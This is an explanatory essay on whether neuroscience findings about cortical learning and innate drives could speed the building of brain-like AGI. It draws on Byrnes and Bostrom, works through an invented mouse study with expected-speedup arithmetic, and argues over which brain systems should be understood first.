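# Capability hazards of neuroscience research relevant to brain-like AGI

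## What the hazard is and who has to decide about it

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm, study the brain because future AI may learn and pursue goals much as brains do. People who understand how such a system works have a better chance of controlling it, but also a better chance of building it. A capability hazard is the risk that a finding helps people build more powerful AI before they can make it safe. Neuroscience carries some of this risk wherever it explains how brains produce intelligence.

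A safety researcher who has spent two years reading about the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, may come to believe she understands something about how it learns. If she is right, her colleagues need to know, because they cannot plan for a system they misunderstand. But an AI company could also use the idea, and would probably get further with it in a month than she would in a year. If she is wrong, publishing does little harm and brings her the criticism she needs. She cannot find out whether she is right without showing the idea to somebody.

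### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can work things out and get things done across as wide a range of problems as capable people can. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of AGI built on the same main principles of learning and motivation as the human brain, whether its programmers copy those principles from neuroscience or discover them independently. Keeping neuroscience findings secret would therefore prevent only the copying. Brain-like AGI need not resemble any person, and the term does not cover whole brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does.

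Much of the thinking about this scenario comes from the physicist Steven Byrnes. According to his page, *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, he has studied AGI safety since 2019 and now works at the nonprofit Astera Institute. He published his account as a series of blog posts in 2022, has revised it several times since, and has also released it as a preprint, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*.

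Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for computers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. "Model-based" means that it also builds a picture of the world and plans with it. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores, and so determines which outcomes count as good or bad. Byrnes thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get most of their ability from imitating human text, so he doubts that their fairly good behaviour is much evidence of how a brain-like system would behave.

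### The two-subsystem model

Byrnes (2022), in *Two subsystems*, divides the brain into parts that must learn before they are useful to the animal and parts that work from birth. He calls the first group the Learning subsystem. It makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and consists chiefly of the cortex, the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions) and the cerebellum (at the back of the skull, best known for coordinating movement). The rest is the Steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It holds evolved reflexes and drives, such as hunger, pain, the fear of heights and the drive to seek out other people.

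Byrnes (2022), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, claims that the cortex learns from scratch, by which he means that its initial outputs help the animal no more often than random outputs would. An untrained artificial neural network with random weights is similarly useless. On his view, the genes supply no ready-made content, but they do supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns, so he does not claim that the cortex is a blank slate.

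In machine learning, the same learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on which game's results earn it a reward. Byrnes argues that a squirrel's cortex and a human's run broadly similar algorithms, and that squirrels learn to bury nuts while humans learn to seek their neighbours' respect in good part because their Steering subsystems reward different things. If people write brain-like AGI, its source code will likewise contain a learning algorithm and a separate slot for a reward function, into which the programmers can put whatever they like. Discoveries about the cortex bear mostly on the algorithm, while discoveries about the hypothalamus bear mostly on what might go in the slot, which is why Byrnes would like researchers to understand the drives first.

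In this model, the Steering subsystem cannot read the concepts that the Learning subsystem has acquired. Mice, for instance, have an innate circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, as a swooping bird does. That circuit has its own crude visual detector in the brainstem. It could not have used the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns afresh in each mouse, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent "dark shape overhead". The genome also cannot specify which neurons will represent debt, popularity or a friend's bad news. Innate human social drives plainly respond to such things, so some route must carry the information from learned concepts to innate circuits. Nobody has yet fully worked out that route for these drives.

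### How far to trust the model

This is a hypothesis, and neuroscientists dispute it. Byrnes finds it surprisingly hard to say how many accept it, because few of them put the question in his terms. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorists Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George as likely allies. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolved training signals shape different parts of the cortex. Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, along with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. They hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised mental machinery. Others compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained.

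The critics have evidence for their view. The same cortical regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and damage to one of them can take away a single ability, such as recognising faces, sometimes permanently. Some mammals can also do complicated things within hours of birth. Byrnes replies that innate wiring sends similar inputs to similar places in every brain, so similar specialised regions will form there even if each one learns from scratch. He attributes newborns' skills to the brainstem, and can cite the developmental scientists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argued in 2023 that cortical control of eye, face, head and limb movements is absent at birth and emerges over the first year and beyond.

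He also argues that a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly dictate every connection of the adult cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. That seems right, though a genome might still bias the wiring. He says his confidence rests most on having spent years assuming the hypothesis and repeatedly finding satisfying explanations with it. That experience is harder to share, and someone without it should be less confident in the hypothesis.

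Byrnes's account may remind some readers of the "triune brain", the discredited theory of a lizard brain with newer layers on top. Byrnes admits the likeness but rejects the theory's evolutionary story, because the earliest vertebrates already had the precursors of all the supposed layers.

Some decisions about publishing depend more than others on which model of the brain is right. If Pinker's side is right, a rule for how cortical connections change is a smaller part of what makes people intelligent, and a paper that reveals it gives away less. Much of the rest lies in evolved machinery that someone would have to decipher piece by piece. If Byrnes is right, a fairly compact set of principles accounts for most of human intelligence, and each principle is worth more to a company trying to build AGI.

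### Why Byrnes calls it a threat

Byrnes treats brain-like AGI as a threat model, a description of a danger that people can prepare for. He expects it to arrive whether or not he approves, and thinks it will probably kill everyone if nobody solves the safety problem first. People tend to assume that anyone who works on brain-like AGI wants it built, but Byrnes compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, not to an enthusiast who works on the safety of rocket engines.

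In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes asks which drives developers would build into the reward system of a brain-like AGI. They would need to include whatever general intelligence requires, perhaps a drive for curiosity early in training. They would probably add a drive for something they want, such as a better solar cell or a larger bank balance. They would leave out compassion and guilt, because nobody knows how the brain produces them and the system would be intelligent without them. Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world despite lacking some of the usual social instincts, as evidence that intelligence does not depend on those instincts. A machine could therefore think the way humans do without sharing any human motivations.

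Hawkins accepts the two-part model but denies that it implies a danger of catastrophic accidents, so the model does not by itself settle whether that danger exists. Someone who agrees with Hawkins may still want to slow some neuroscience for other reasons, but will consider the capability hazard, as defined here, small.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard lies in a general principle that a competent person could develop without being given the details. For example, just knowing that a fission bomb is possible was very useful.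 An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous fact that is already public, so that others no longer have to search for it.

Capability hazard falls under another of his headings, development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people new powers that lead to harm even without a particular enemy waiting to use them. His main example is the quantum and particle physicists who laid the foundations for the atomic bomb, many of whom had entered the profession for the joy of discovery. He also lists neuroscience among the fields that may help people build AI. Capability hazard adds a condition about order. A finding that speeds up AI does this kind of damage only if the AI arrives before the means of making it safe, so judging the finding requires some view of how both are progressing.

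Bostrom catalogued the harms but left open how they weigh against the benefits, and he did not conclude that scientists should keep more secrets. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because societies already invest too little in knowledge. When a response is needed, it can be as mild as putting less effort into certain questions. He warned that clumsy suppression draws attention to what it is meant to hide, and that secrecy policies have a history of serving the people who run them. He also observed that scholars tend to believe their own field deserves promotion, and one of the two responses he sketched was to have less prejudiced outsiders help decide. That gives two reasons to doubt our researcher's judgment, since she has a stake both in neuroscience and in the importance of her own idea.

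### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that a ban on a feasible and commercially valuable technology will probably be broken, and that for some technologies even one violation is unacceptable. But people have some influence over how fast different technologies are developed, and perhaps over which comes first. In his view, they should use it to have vaccines and sensors ready before biological weapons arrive, for example. He regarded advances that help attack and defence equally as roughly neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them.

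In the same passage, Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth getting early, which complicates citing the passage as a reason to slow AI down. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that it could help with other dangers. The policy is to favour protective technologies, but it does not specify which technologies are protective, so two people who both accept it can still disagree about whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

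Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, offer a more cautious version. They treat it as one of several ways to think about governing innovation. It helps only when someone can both foresee what a technology will do and alter its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They name government research funders, philanthropic funders and companies among those who could apply it. In brain research, foreseeing a technology's effects is harder than altering its timing, because a laboratory seldom knows what its results will be good for, and the same data may yield findings about both motivation and learning.

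### Who decides

At least four parties share control over what happens to a finding, and they can act at different times.

| Who | What they control | When |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Choice of topic, wording, who sees the first draft, date of release | From the first idea until the work is public |
| Funder | Which topics and tools get money, and any conditions on sharing | Before the work starts, and again at renewal |
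| Institute | Shared equipment, rules on posting data, internal review of drafts | Throughout, though its rules change slowly |
| Reviewer | Whether a proposal or paper goes forward, and which details it must include | At the proposal, then after the results exist |

Byrnes's career shows how much the people who decide about a hazard can vary. According to his page, he began in his free time, when no funder or institute had any say over what he wrote, so he alone could weigh the hazard. A grant supported him from March 2021 to August 2022, and during that period he published the original series on a blog, without journal review. He later joined an institute. A neuroscientist with a large laboratory is in nearly the opposite position from the one he started in, because her grant fixed her tools years ago and her funder or institute may require her to post her data.

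Journal reviewers often see a paper too late to control its release. If the authors have already posted a preprint, a reviewer can still change the wording of the final version but has little power over who reads the work or when. Funders have the most freedom to act, but they have to decide when they know least about what the work will find.

### An invented paper

The following paper is an invented example, but it starts from real science. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, parenting and sociability, as Byrnes notes in his 2026 summary.

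A small university laboratory studies a group of cells in the mouse hypothalamus that makes company rewarding. The cells respond innately to the touch and smell of another mouse. They also respond when a mouse just hears a familiar cage-mate behind a screen. This is odd because the mouse had to learn who its cage-mate is, and that knowledge is stored in the cortex, where the hypothalamus has no direct access to it. The team finds that a relay between the two regions receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict when the touch and smell detectors are about to fire. After the mice have spent a few days together, the cage-mate's sound alone sets off the prediction, and the hypothalamic cells respond to the prediction as they do to touch and smell. This result would be valuable for AI safety because it suggests how a programmer might tie an artificial social drive to a concept, such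 as "a person", that the machine has to learn for itself.

To prove their case, the team had to follow cells in the cortex over the days when each mouse was getting to know its companion. One figure in the supplement shows when those cells change their connections and which chemical signal must be present for the change to last. This is a small part of the cortex's learning rule. The team also plans to post its recordings and analysis code. Two larger groups are recording from the same cortical area for other purposes, but as far as the team knows, nobody else is studying the relay.

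In Bostrom's terms, the learning rule is an idea hazard and the recordings are a data hazard. Highlighting the rule in the paper's title would add an attention hazard, even if the rule had already appeared in an older paper that few people had read. The funder could have asked at the outset for a design that recorded less of the cortex. The institute requires its staff to post their data. A reviewer who knows nothing about AI safety may well call the supplementary figure the most original thing in the paper and ask the team to move it into the main text. The researchers could cut the figure instead, but a sceptic could then fairly ask whether the relay had learned from the cortex at all.

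## Estimating how much a brain finding would speed up AI

The supplementary figure in the hypothetical mouse study shows a small part of the cortex's learning rule. The finding can speed up AI only if somebody turns it into a program that does something better than existing programs do. Even then, the team is responsible only for the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier something happens because of their work, given that others might have done the same work later.

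### From a paper to a working program

Even if the figure is correct, a theorist still has to separate the principle from the biology. The chemical might signal prediction errors to the cells, or it might just keep them healthy enough to change. A programmer would have no use for the second role. If the chemical does signal errors, the theorist can write an equation for how much each connection should change. Someone then programs a toy model, a small network that learns a simple task by this rule.

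Nearly all commercial AI systems learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce the error. A learning rule found in the brain would speed up AI only if it outperformed backpropagation at something people want, and continued to do so as networks grew, on chips that suit backpropagation very well.

Many neuroscience findings never get a serious try in AI. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, lists recent discoveries that machine-learning researchers still need to hear about. One is a form of plasticity in which a single event strengthens connections that were active seconds earlier. Neuroscientists described it in 2017 in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. This published learning rule from a mammal's brain is a very close real counterpart to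 the invented figure, yet eight years later it was still on a list of things for AI researchers to look at.

Other findings get only as far as a toy model. According to the survey, conventional computers will eventually limit learning rules that depend on spikes, the brief pulses by which neurons communicate. But people would certainly use a better rule. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) point out in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that computers lack an efficient way to assign credit for errors in recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself. Brains do this on about 20 watts. A full account of how they do it would be very valuable to an AI company, and the invented figure is a small part of such an account.

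### What AI has taken from brain research

The best example of AI borrowing an idea from neuroscience comes from research on the visual cortex. From 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one exact place in the animal's view, while others responded to the same edge anywhere within a small region. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network modelled on these two kinds of cell. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image, to read handwritten digits. Convolutional networks became the dominant method for image recognition after one won a major contest in 2012.

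The idea therefore took thirty years to lead to a useful program and more than fifty to change an industry. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* partly credits signal processing and gradient-based optimisation for convolutional networks. Engineers might have developed these networks without the cat research, though nobody can say how much later.

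Reinforcement learning is a more doubtful case. Zador and colleagues write that insights into animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired it. The founders of the field did draw on the psychology of conditioning, but the claim about neural activity is harder to defend. Richard Sutton set out temporal-difference learning in 1988. In this method, a program keeps predicting its future reward and corrects each prediction using the next one, which is based on slightly more information. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the method's error signal, firing in a burst at an unexpected reward and pausing when an expected one fails to arrive. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link* traces reinforcement learning to control theory and likewise calls the dopamine result a later convergence. Suppressing the dopamine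 recordings would therefore not have delayed the algorithm.

A program that uses experience replay stores its past experiences and learns from them again later. Long-Ji Lin described the technique for reinforcement learning in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. DeepMind then used experience replay in the program that learned to play Atari games, and described the mechanism as biologically inspired in its 2015 paper. The company's co-founder Demis Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, so the biology may well have encouraged the choice, but it did not supply the algorithm.

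People also tend to credit neuroscience for AI techniques after the fact. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, has traced dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, to the unreliable firing of neurons. But the 2014 paper that described dropout in full cited a theory about the role of sex in evolution as its motivation.

Neuroscience and AI researchers exchange ideas less than they once did. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) acknowledged this in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, though they wanted more exchange. Zador and colleagues concede the same, and add that the guidance AI still takes from neuroscience often rests on findings that are decades old. Both groups argue for more work of the kind they do, which makes the concession more credible.

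The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, draws little on the brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains that a transformer lacks recurrent connections and any internal sense of time. Its "attention" step multiplies what a neuroscientist would regard as two sets of neural activity, which neurons could do only awkwardly. Zador and colleagues say that the brain's attention mechanisms loosely inspired this step.

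Citation counts are mostly consistent with this history. *evolution of AI* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that AI research relied less and less on psychology and cognitive science. A more recent analysis in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* series found that the link between neuroscience and AI is real and growing, but narrow and mostly about tools. One published reply objected that citations miss the ideas people bring with them when they change fields.

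A ferret experiment from 2000 illustrates that objection well. Researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which then developed many features of visual cortex. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell says that Jeff Hawkins popularised the experiment in a 2004 book as evidence for a single cortical learning algorithm, and thinks it probably helped set the stage for deep learning. If so, the experiment gave AI researchers confidence in a general approach, and counting citations in machine-learning papers would capture little of that influence. This is a mild form of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and researchers would find this sort of influence the hardest to foresee.

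### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). One module plans slowly and another works out details quickly, imitating how the brain processes information at several speeds. The network has 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids being transformed and must infer the rule. Discussion of the model on social media drew over four million views.

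*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests of HRM by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. HRM scored 32% on puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered the 32% impressive for such a small network, and then examined the model's components to find out what produced the score.

The testers replaced HRM's two-module design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. When each network made only one pass at a puzzle, they scored the same. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

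Most of HRM's score came from elsewhere. The model feeds its draft answer back into itself and revises it. Allowing one revision during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Training with up to 16 passes added more than 15 points even when the finished model could make only one pass. The choice of training puzzles mattered too. HRM had learned from the worked examples of 960 puzzles, including the 400 on which its makers tested it. When ARC Prize dropped the other 560 from training, the model still reached 31%, so it was mostly fitting itself to the test puzzles.

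Later work supports this conclusion. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two more sets of removal experiments showing that the hierarchy was not the main cause of HRM's performance. It also describes other changes that raised the model's score on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that a simpler successor depends on a label identifying each puzzle, and that its score fell to zero when the label was blank or random.

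Anyone who wanted the useful part of HRM, its loop, could have taken it from the Universal Transformer, an earlier machine-learning design that ARC Prize notes is similar. This holds even if, as a defender of brain-inspired AI could argue, the loop is also brain-like because feedback is everywhere in the cortex. HRM borrowed a loose idea about hierarchy, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen with a measured learning rule. When someone claims that a system works because it resembles the brain, reviewers can ask how its score changes when the brain-like feature is removed.

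### Why the record may mislead

Byrnes would expect a record this thin even if neuroscience were close to becoming dangerous. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. There are dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and the simulations built on them have no practical use. A programmer could run a correct and complete theory and get something that sees, plans and invents, but a theory missing one essential part might do none of this. The lack of applications is therefore weak evidence about how close anyone is to a complete theory.

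He thinks the advances that lead to AGI will come from researchers who play with toy models and post their papers and code for anyone to use. Once some of them broadly understand how the brain figures things out, he expects them to find about 100,000 detailed papers already written, with tricks they can copy when they get stuck. That number is believable, since The Transmitter's *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* maps a set five times as large.

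Byrnes guesses that getting from a brain-like system that does something visibly impressive to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. He reads *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, as implying that the same step would take millions of person-years.

Byrnes's number is so low because he thinks language models reach a human level quickly by imitating people and then run short of people to imitate. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more. Byrnes also suspects that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system. If that is right, thousands of people could use a finding without access to a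 large company's data centre.

He replies to the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful method by arguing that people sometimes overlook valuable ideas for a long time. One of his examples is wheels on suitcases, which are a far smaller invention than superintelligence but do show that even a simple, profitable idea can arrive late.

These estimates are Byrnes's own guesses, and he presents them that way. No experiment supports the figure of 0 to 30 person-years. It follows from his belief that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, and someone who doubts that such a core exists has no reason to accept the figure.

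Byrnes's argument also applies to the invented paper. If 100,000 detailed papers are already waiting, one more detail adds almost nothing. The hazard comes from the outline that would make those papers useful. On his account, a laboratory that measures one more property of one more type of cell has little to worry about, while a theorist might have a good deal.

### Replies to Byrnes

Some critics think machine learning has already discovered most of what the cortex does. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both fields, has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Cannell made a related argument a decade ago. He agrees with Byrnes that the cortex runs a general learning algorithm, but notes that many different algorithms develop cortex-like features when trained on the right sensory data. Critics add that several alternatives to the transformer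 now perform about as well as it does, but no better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. If so, machine-learning researchers already know most of what the mouse laboratory is worried about revealing.

The evidence for this reply is strongest for perception. An artificial network that develops edge detectors like a cat's has matched only the early visual cortex, whose function is far removed from long-term planning. Rival designs may also perform similarly because they all share something, such as training by imitation, in which case a different approach might still do much better. In another version of the reply, the gap lies outside the cortex, in the older structures beneath it, and the reward function itself would be a missing ingredient of capability.

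Other critics deny that there is a simple core to find. They object that Byrnes cites the brain as proof that intelligence can be simple, though the brain is messier than any language model. He answers that some 25,000 genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain, and that humans invented farming and rockets with a brain design that has changed little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. This shows that the instructions for building a brain are short compared with a description of an adult brain. But they may still take a few people more than a few years to work out, because even an uncommented program of a few megabytes can take a very long time to understand.

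The most common objection among AI safety researchers is that scaled-up language models will reach AGI first. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people in the field assume this when they think about AI. If they are right, a finding about the cortex that comes out in 2027 would not bring AGI any sooner, because language models would get there without it. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever reach AGI, although he conceded in early 2026 that they had become more capable than he would have guessed.

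Cheap computing is a reason for concern even though neuroscience is an old field and, as a sceptic might add, could easily take another fifty years. One 2025 estimate put the price of as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime at roughly $200,000, on course to fall to about $30,000 within five years. The next generation of theorists will be able to test a correct theory of the cortex at full size on an ordinary research grant, which earlier generations could not have done at all.

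### The estimate for the invented paper

To illustrate, suppose the rule in the supplementary figure has a 10% chance of being correct and usable. If it is, there is a 20% chance that people adopt it in a system that matters. Suppose also that one of the two larger groups recording from the same area would have published the rule 12 months later anyway.

0.1 × 0.2 × 12 months = 0.24 months, or about a week.

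The one-week speedup is an average of two possible outcomes. There is a 98% chance that the figure makes no difference, and a 2% chance that it lets somebody get the rule a year early.

The calculation also generously assumes that finding the rule a year sooner brings AGI a year sooner. If some other essential piece is still ten years away, the rule can't lead to AGI until that piece is found. A fuller estimate would multiply by the share of the saved time that brings AGI forward, which is probably well below one for most findings. Someone who gives brain-like AGI only a one-in-five chance of arriving before language models reach AGI would multiply by another 0.2, which reduces the estimate from a week to about a day and a half.

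The estimate is the product of its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the estimate. The input with the widest range of reasonable values therefore affects the estimate most.

| What changes | Range | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × 0.2 × 12 months | About 7 days |
| Chance that it is correct and usable | 0.05 to 0.2 | 4 to 15 days |
| Chance of adoption | 0.02 to 0.5 | Under 1 day to 18 days |
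| Months until others find it | 6 to 24 | 4 to 15 days |

The largest uncertainty in the estimate is whether anyone in AI will use the finding. The laboratory can judge fairly well whether its own result is sound, and it knows roughly what its rivals are recording. The low end of the range is plausible because published learning rules have gone unused at scale before, while the high end fits Byrnes's description of thousands of people with cheap hardware. An hour with someone who builds AI systems would probably improve the estimate more than another month of analysing mouse data, though the conversation would itself disclose a little about the finding.

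### AI agents that read the literature

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as search engines and code. If agents can find ideas in published neuroscience and test them, withholding one more paper might seem pointless, since so much is already public.

AI agents would be well suited to part of the work. Human readers cannot keep up with half a million papers, and writing a toy model from a published equation is the kind of programming that agents now do quickly. They may also have some understanding of the subject. In November 2024, Neuroscience News reported a study in which language models predicted the outcomes of neuroscience experiments more accurately than human experts did, and models have improved a great deal since. But predicting a result is different from knowing which of many results reveals a principle. Many findings in the literature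 are also wrong, or hold only for one kind of cell in one kind of mouse. Agents can test a learning rule in software, but some disputes over these findings can be settled only by new experiments.

For the invented paper, such agents would make adoption more likely, because noticing a rule in a supplement would no longer take a curious human. They would also shorten the wait, because an agent might piece together the same rule from older papers. If adoption rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the wait falls from 12 months to 4, the two changes cancel out and the average speed-up is still 0.24 months. Good agents therefore support openness less than they first appear to, and whether they favour publishing depends on whether the missing information is already in print. Withholding the figure gains very little time if the rule follows from existing papers, but if the rule depends on a new measurement,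 the wait stays at 12 months while adoption triples, and the average speed-up rises to about three weeks.

Putting the figure in a supplement also hides it less well than it used to, because an AI agent will read the supplement as readily as the abstract, even though a busy engineer might never open it.

### A small chance of a large effect

The calculation so far omits the possibility that worries Byrnes most, that a finding completes the outline. A 1% chance that the figure is the missing piece and brings AGI forward by five years would add 0.01 × 60 months, or 0.6 months (about 18 days). The average would rise from about 7 days to about 25, with more than two-thirds of it coming from an event that almost certainly won't happen. There would then be little point in arguing over whether adoption is 0.2 or 0.3.

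But 1% is very high for an ordinary paper. If fifty independent laboratories each published a paper with that chance, the probability that at least one brought AGI forward by five years would be roughly 40%. Neuroscientists publish far more than fifty papers on cortical learning, and only a few can supply the missing piece, so the average chance per paper must be much lower. At one in a thousand, the possibility of a five-year speedup adds about two days to the expected speedup.

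The researcher should start from roughly that number and move up only for a reason particular to her finding. There is little reason to do so in the mouse study, since the figure covers a small part of one rule and two other groups are close behind. She would have more reason if her rule explained several puzzling results at once, if nobody else were working along the same lines, or if a toy model she had expected to fail had learned something difficult on its first run.

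## Deciding which part of the brain should be understood first

The drawback of the invented mouse paper is the speed-up of about a week. The paper also explains part of a social drive, which safety researchers may need to understand before anyone builds brain-like AGI. How much this benefit matters depends on which part of the brain people should understand first.

### The ordering argument

Byrnes's argument for starting with the Steering subsystem runs roughly as follows:

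1. Once people understand the Learning subsystem's algorithms, somebody will start building superhuman AGI almost immediately.
2. Those algorithms contain no compassion, which grows out of innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem.
3. If people understand the cortex first, they will be experimenting with AGI-capable algorithms, and anyone who wants the system to be compassionate will not know how to make it so.
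4. If people understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, they will already know how when the algorithms arrive.

He concludes that the hypothalamus and brainstem should be understood first, ideally by a wide margin. The order would matter even to people who hope for whole brain emulation instead. If they understood the cortex but not the drives, they might produce an emulation as clever as the original person but with the wrong motivations, so it would lack what made copying a decent person seem safe.

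The claim that people "will know how" is the weakest part of the argument. An engineer who understood human compassion perfectly would still have to decide what to copy, because the same circuits also produce jealousy and the hunger for status. Byrnes suggests turning jealousy off and sympathy up, but nobody has tested whether a set of drives still works after such editing. He admits that an instinct may have no tidy logic, since evolution could have kept a reaction that helped our ancestors in 500 common situations and hurt them in 499 others. He also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, in which case studying mice would reveal less about them.

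People might also find a safe reward function without any neuroscience. Byrnes would not be surprised if good ones existed that resemble nothing in an animal. One reader of his work proposed training a neural network to recognise good behaviour and using it to assign rewards. Byrnes was open to this but did not know what training examples to use. So knowledge of human drives improves the odds of a safe system without guaranteeing one. The argument for understanding those drives first still holds on that weaker claim, but a head start on them is then worth less.

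### Where neuroscientists work now

Byrnes believes the field is studying the brain in the wrong order. He says almost all of the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They look at the Steering subsystem only where it connects to the learning algorithms, for instance at the dopamine cells that broadcast reward signals. They therefore study how a reward changes what the brain has learned, but not how the brain calculates that reward, which is what Byrnes wants to know. He gives no count of researchers, so this is one well-read person's impression.

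The Thousand Brains Project fits his description. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) present Monty, an early AI system made of repeating modules that imitate the cortex's columns, and they have released the code. They want the design to handle any task the human neocortex can. Their list of target abilities ranges from recognising an object by moving one sensor over it to modelling other minds, and includes no social drives.

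Byrnes also thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits look much alike from one area to the next, so a theorist who understands one patch has a start on the rest. Those other two regions contain hundreds of peculiar circuits that each do a specific job, and few researchers study them unless a disease is involved. Neuroscientists know a lot about the cells that control hunger, for example, because they study obesity. If he is right, the learning side of the brain, which includes the cortex, will probably be understood first unless somebody intervenes.

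### Whether the cortex should come later

People who agree on the order in which parts of the brain should be understood can still disagree about the timing. Byrnes weighs three considerations in deciding whether he wants people to understand the cortex earlier or later.

If brain-like AGI arrives later, safety researchers will have more time. Byrnes thinks this is very important, so he wants researchers to put off understanding the cortex for as long as possible.

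A later date for brain-like AGI also makes it more likely that AGI arrives by another route. He gives this little weight because he expects the other routes to stall and brain-like algorithms to come anyway. If language models can get to AGI, he thinks they will do so too soon for any other research programme to matter. And if the two routes were close enough that extra effort could decide which came first, he does not know which one he would help.

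The rest of the world will change in the meantime. Commercial and international rivalry could ease or intensify, and computer security could get better or worse. Chips will presumably get cheaper, unless a war destroys the factories in Taiwan. Every year also brings some chance of an engineered pandemic. None of these considerations sways Byrnes much in either direction.

He gives priority to time for safety research because it is the only consideration whose direction is clear. That is reasonable, but someone with firmer views about the alternatives would decide differently. A person who thinks imitating humans makes language models fairly safe has an extra reason to delay understanding the cortex, since the delay gives that safer route a better chance. A person who expects a war over AI might want to understand the cortex sooner.

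The extra time also helps only if someone uses it. In 2021 Byrnes wrote that he might be the only person working on how to install motivations in a machine modelled on the cortex. If he was right, a year's delay at that point would have added one person-year of work on that problem.

### A model of lead and total time

A small illustrative model shows how the order and the date trade off. The mouse paper and the model's numbers for it are invented.

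Suppose a project brings forward the day when people understand the learning algorithms by a months, and the day when they understand the social drives by b months. Call the time between those two days the lead, and count it as positive when the drives come first. The project lengthens the lead by b − a. It also shortens the total time before AGI by a, if AGI follows directly from the algorithms. Let an extra month of lead be worth w1 and an extra month of total time be worth w2. The project does more good than harm when

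w1 × (b − a) > w2 × a

which is the same as

b/a > 1 + w2/w1.

Someone who doesn't care about total time can set w2 to zero, but b still has to exceed a, because otherwise the learning side gains ground.

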